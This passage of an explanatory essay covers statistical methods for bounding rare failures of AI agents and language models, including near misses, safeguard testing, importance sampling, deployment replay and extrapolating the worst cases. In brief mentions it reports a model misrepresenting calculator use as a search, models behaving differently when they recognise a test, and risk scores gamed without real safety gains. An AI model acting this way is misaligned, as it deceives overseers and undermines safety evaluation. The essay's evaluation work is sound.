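Waymo's figures allow a partial check. Its human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for each one that causes a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes should have included about ten serious ones. There were only three, a number that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The human ratio therefore didn't carry over to Waymo, although in this case the error would have made Waymo look more dangerous than it was. Deaths are still too few for the same check. If fatal crashes had fallen by 82%,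 as injury crashes did, the expected number would be about one or fewer, and chance could explain the two that occurred.

### Precursors for an agent

For the software agent, a natural precursor is an unauthorised action that somebody could undo. Suppose the organisation finds 60 of these in the 30,000 tasks, or one per 500. None of the 60 turned into a serious incident, so by the rule of three, at most 5% of such actions do. Multiplying 5% by 1 in 500 gives 1 in 10,000, which is the bound the organisation already had. Counting precursors can improve the bound only if other evidence shows what share of them become serious incidents.

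The ratio could come from older agents. If they took 1,000 such actions and caused five serious incidents, the ratio is 1 in 200, and the new agent's estimated incident rate is 1 in 100,000, which equals the tolerable rate. But five incidents are too few to measure the ratio well. Its 95% interval runs from about 1 in 620 to 1 in 86, so the new agent's rate could be anywhere from 1 in 310,000 to 1 in 43,000, even if it has the same ratio as the older agents.

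The ratio of accidents to precursors may differ between systems, especially if the developer has been trying to reduce the precursor. Training an agent to stop making small unauthorised edits could halve the number of precursors without affecting whatever makes it delete a database. The estimated rate of deletions would also halve, even though the agent would be just as likely to delete a database as before.

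### Near misses on the space shuttle

A near miss is a precursor in which luck or a last safeguard prevented the incident. People can easily mistake it for evidence of safety because nothing terrible happened.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Shuttles had returned safely from all 24 earlier flights, which gives an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of loss per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of a loss at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

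The 24 flights couldn't settle this disagreement, because the chance of all 24 returning safely was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were. The accident settled it, since a loss within 25 flights was about 900 times more likely at the engineers' rate than at the managers'. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

Before the Challenger accident, there was better evidence of the shuttle's risk than its clean record. Each shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets as boosters, and about 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought that even with great care, a failure rate as low as 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. On several flights, hot gas had also eroded the rubber seals in the boosters' joints or leaked past them.

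Officials took the flights that survived this damage as evidence that the damage was acceptable. On one flight, the erosion had reached a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal didn't fail until it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers didn't intend the beam to crack. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights, and the formula for predicting it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the erosion might be much worse on the next flight.

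NASA also changed what counted as a failure. Under the aviation regulator's rules, a cracked turbine blade was a failure. NASA came to count only blades that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. An organisation that reclassifies its AI agent's blocked actions as normal behaviour would lose its warnings in the same way.

Feynman instead made a rough estimate from the main engines' past failures. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission takes about 500 seconds of running, so the chance of a surprise would be 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's managers claimed 1 in 100,000 for the engines too.

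### Testing the last safeguard

A near miss shows what stopped a mistake from becoming an incident, and an organisation can test that safeguard separately. Suppose the software agent tried to delete live data ten times in its 30,000 tasks, and a safeguard blocked every attempt. At 95% confidence, the safeguard could still miss up to 26% of attempts. The organisation can stage 300 attempts instead of waiting for more real ones, and if the safeguard blocks them all, that upper bound falls to 1%.

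Ten attempts put the upper bound on the attempt rate at about 17 per 30,000 tasks. Multiplying that by 1% gives at most one deletion per 177,000 tasks, which meets the tolerable rate. This combined bound holds with only 90% confidence, and only if the fakes resemble real attempts. It also covers only deletions that have to get past this safeguard.

### Importance sampling

A stress test deliberately includes more dangerous situations than normal use does, so its failure rate is too high to use directly. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each test case a weight:

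weight = share of such cases in operation / share of such cases in the test

The estimated incident rate is the sum of the weights of the failed cases, divided by the number of cases tested.

Suppose the organisation suspects that corrupted files confuse the agent. One real task in 10,000 involves a corrupted file, but the organisation includes a corrupted file in half of its 1,000 test tasks.

| Type of task | Share in operation | Share in the test | Weight | Failures |
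|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted file | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 99.99% | 50% | 2 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 2%, or 20 failures in 1,000 tests. Weighting each failure by 0.0002 gives an estimate of 20 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one incident per 250,000 tasks. Seeing 20 failures at that rate in normal operation would take about five million tasks.

Any error in the weights makes the estimated rate wrong. If one real task in 1,000 involves a corrupted file, rather than the assumed one in 10,000, the true rate is 1 in 25,000, four times the tolerable rate. More testing wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the test doesn't measure how common corrupted files are.

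The ordinary tasks are also a weakness, because a single failure among them would have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to about 1 in 500. The absence of failures in 500 ordinary tasks is therefore only weak evidence of safety, and the 30,000 tasks of real operation are much better evidence about the risk from ordinary tasks.

### Rare answers from language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question safely thousands of times before it gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each question, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When 10,000 answers to each question were sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

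Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid generating so many answers. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. They can calculate these weights exactly because both versions assign an exact probability to every answer. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But the unsafe version can't be too different from the original, or most of its harmful answers will be ones the original would hardly ever give.

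Developers can weight a model's answers exactly and still not know which questions people will ask. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question rose from less than one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 rewordings written by another model. To turn those estimates into an incident rate, a developer would have to know how often users choose each wording.

The methods can also find nothing and return an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe this problem in methods that search for inputs that produce a particular rare output. They instead use *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one case in ten gets past each of six stages on the way to a failure, the probability of failure is one in a million, and testers can estimate each stage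 separately by starting from cases that passed the one before. Their experiments used very small models and outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, similarly devote more of their samples to partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

### Replaying real conversations

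Developers can avoid guessing the mix of questions by taking it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had new OpenAI models write the next reply in conversations users had held with older ones. They compared this method with OpenAI's stress test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 when a new model came out. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the stress test predicted it in seven, about what chance would give. For example, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on stress-test prompts about violent wrongdoing, but its rate of such failures in real use was 44% lower.

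In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast differed from the real rate by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for how often it used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The main cause was that the simulation didn't reproduce the real environment closely enough, not a change in what users asked. Outsiders can make similar forecasts from public conversations, and OpenAI found that 95% of those were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

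Replaying real conversations doesn't make rare failures more common. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A million replayed conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling, but they leave this for future work.

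### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts, and the model will receive a million after release. The riskiest of those million prompts is probably riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much riskier it will be.

They start by estimating the probability *p* that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour, which is useful even if the model has never failed on it. They convert this to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten prompts with the highest scores. If *S* is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*, they fit the line

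ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*

and extend it to rarer prompts. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. In practice, it means that −ln *p* for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in a million (10^−6) chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

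| Number of prompts | Chance of failure on the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

Extrapolating to more prompts magnifies small differences in the test results. If the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts had a 1 in 30,000 chance, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 310 instead of 1 in 60.

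Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been very far off. Larger tests reduced the average error in forecasting the worst of 10,000 from a factor of about 140 with 100 prompts to about 19 with 1,000. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so they tended to err on the safer side.

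The method assumes that the highest scores continue to follow the fitted line and that prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users change their behaviour, and didn't forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. A developer with 1,000 test prompts and a billion prompts after release would need to forecast across six orders of magnitude.

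### When the line is too low

A follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), had less encouraging results with real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. It used the method to forecast the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse examples, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only eight times as large.

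The forecast error has three parts. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The true relationship may also curve away from the line in either direction. The most dangerous part comes from rare kinds of prompt missing from the test, and it always makes the forecast too low. In one experiment, 0.32% of prompts were an especially effective kind of attack. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these, but 891 prompts after release had a 94% chance of containing at least one.

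This probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts about a given substance by giving one model the same instruction. Those prompts were less varied than real users' prompts, so the test could have missed only a few kinds.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures lie closer to the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so developers should check the model with measurements not used in training.

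They prefer extrapolation to importance sampling partly because provoking many severe failures can be dangerous in itself. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, in which a model attacked a real software project, supports this concern. Extrapolation needs only the probability of a failure, but that is much easier to calculate for a single answer than for an agent's day of work.

### Failures without a warning

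Suppose the agent handles every date correctly except 29 February, when it deletes the customer database. It makes no smaller mistakes with dates, so there are no precursors to count. A stress test with corrupted files wouldn't trigger the failure, and importance sampling wouldn't help, because reweighting the results can't account for a case that has no chance of appearing in the test. Extrapolation also fails if all the tested tasks have other dates and the agent has zero chance of failing on them.

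New abilities can create the same problem. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, old conversations may never prompt a new model to use a tool that its predecessor lacked. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

Only real operation can give the organisation evidence about causes that nobody has thought of. If corrupted files cause one incident per 250,000 tasks, as the stress test suggests, the clean record is still consistent with up to one per 10,000 from everything else, and the total could be one per 9,600. Testing corrupted files more thoroughly would hardly change that figure. More clean operation would lower it, and expanding use in stages would limit the damage if an unknown cause appeared. But even a long clean record is no evidence against the 29 February failure unless it includes that date.
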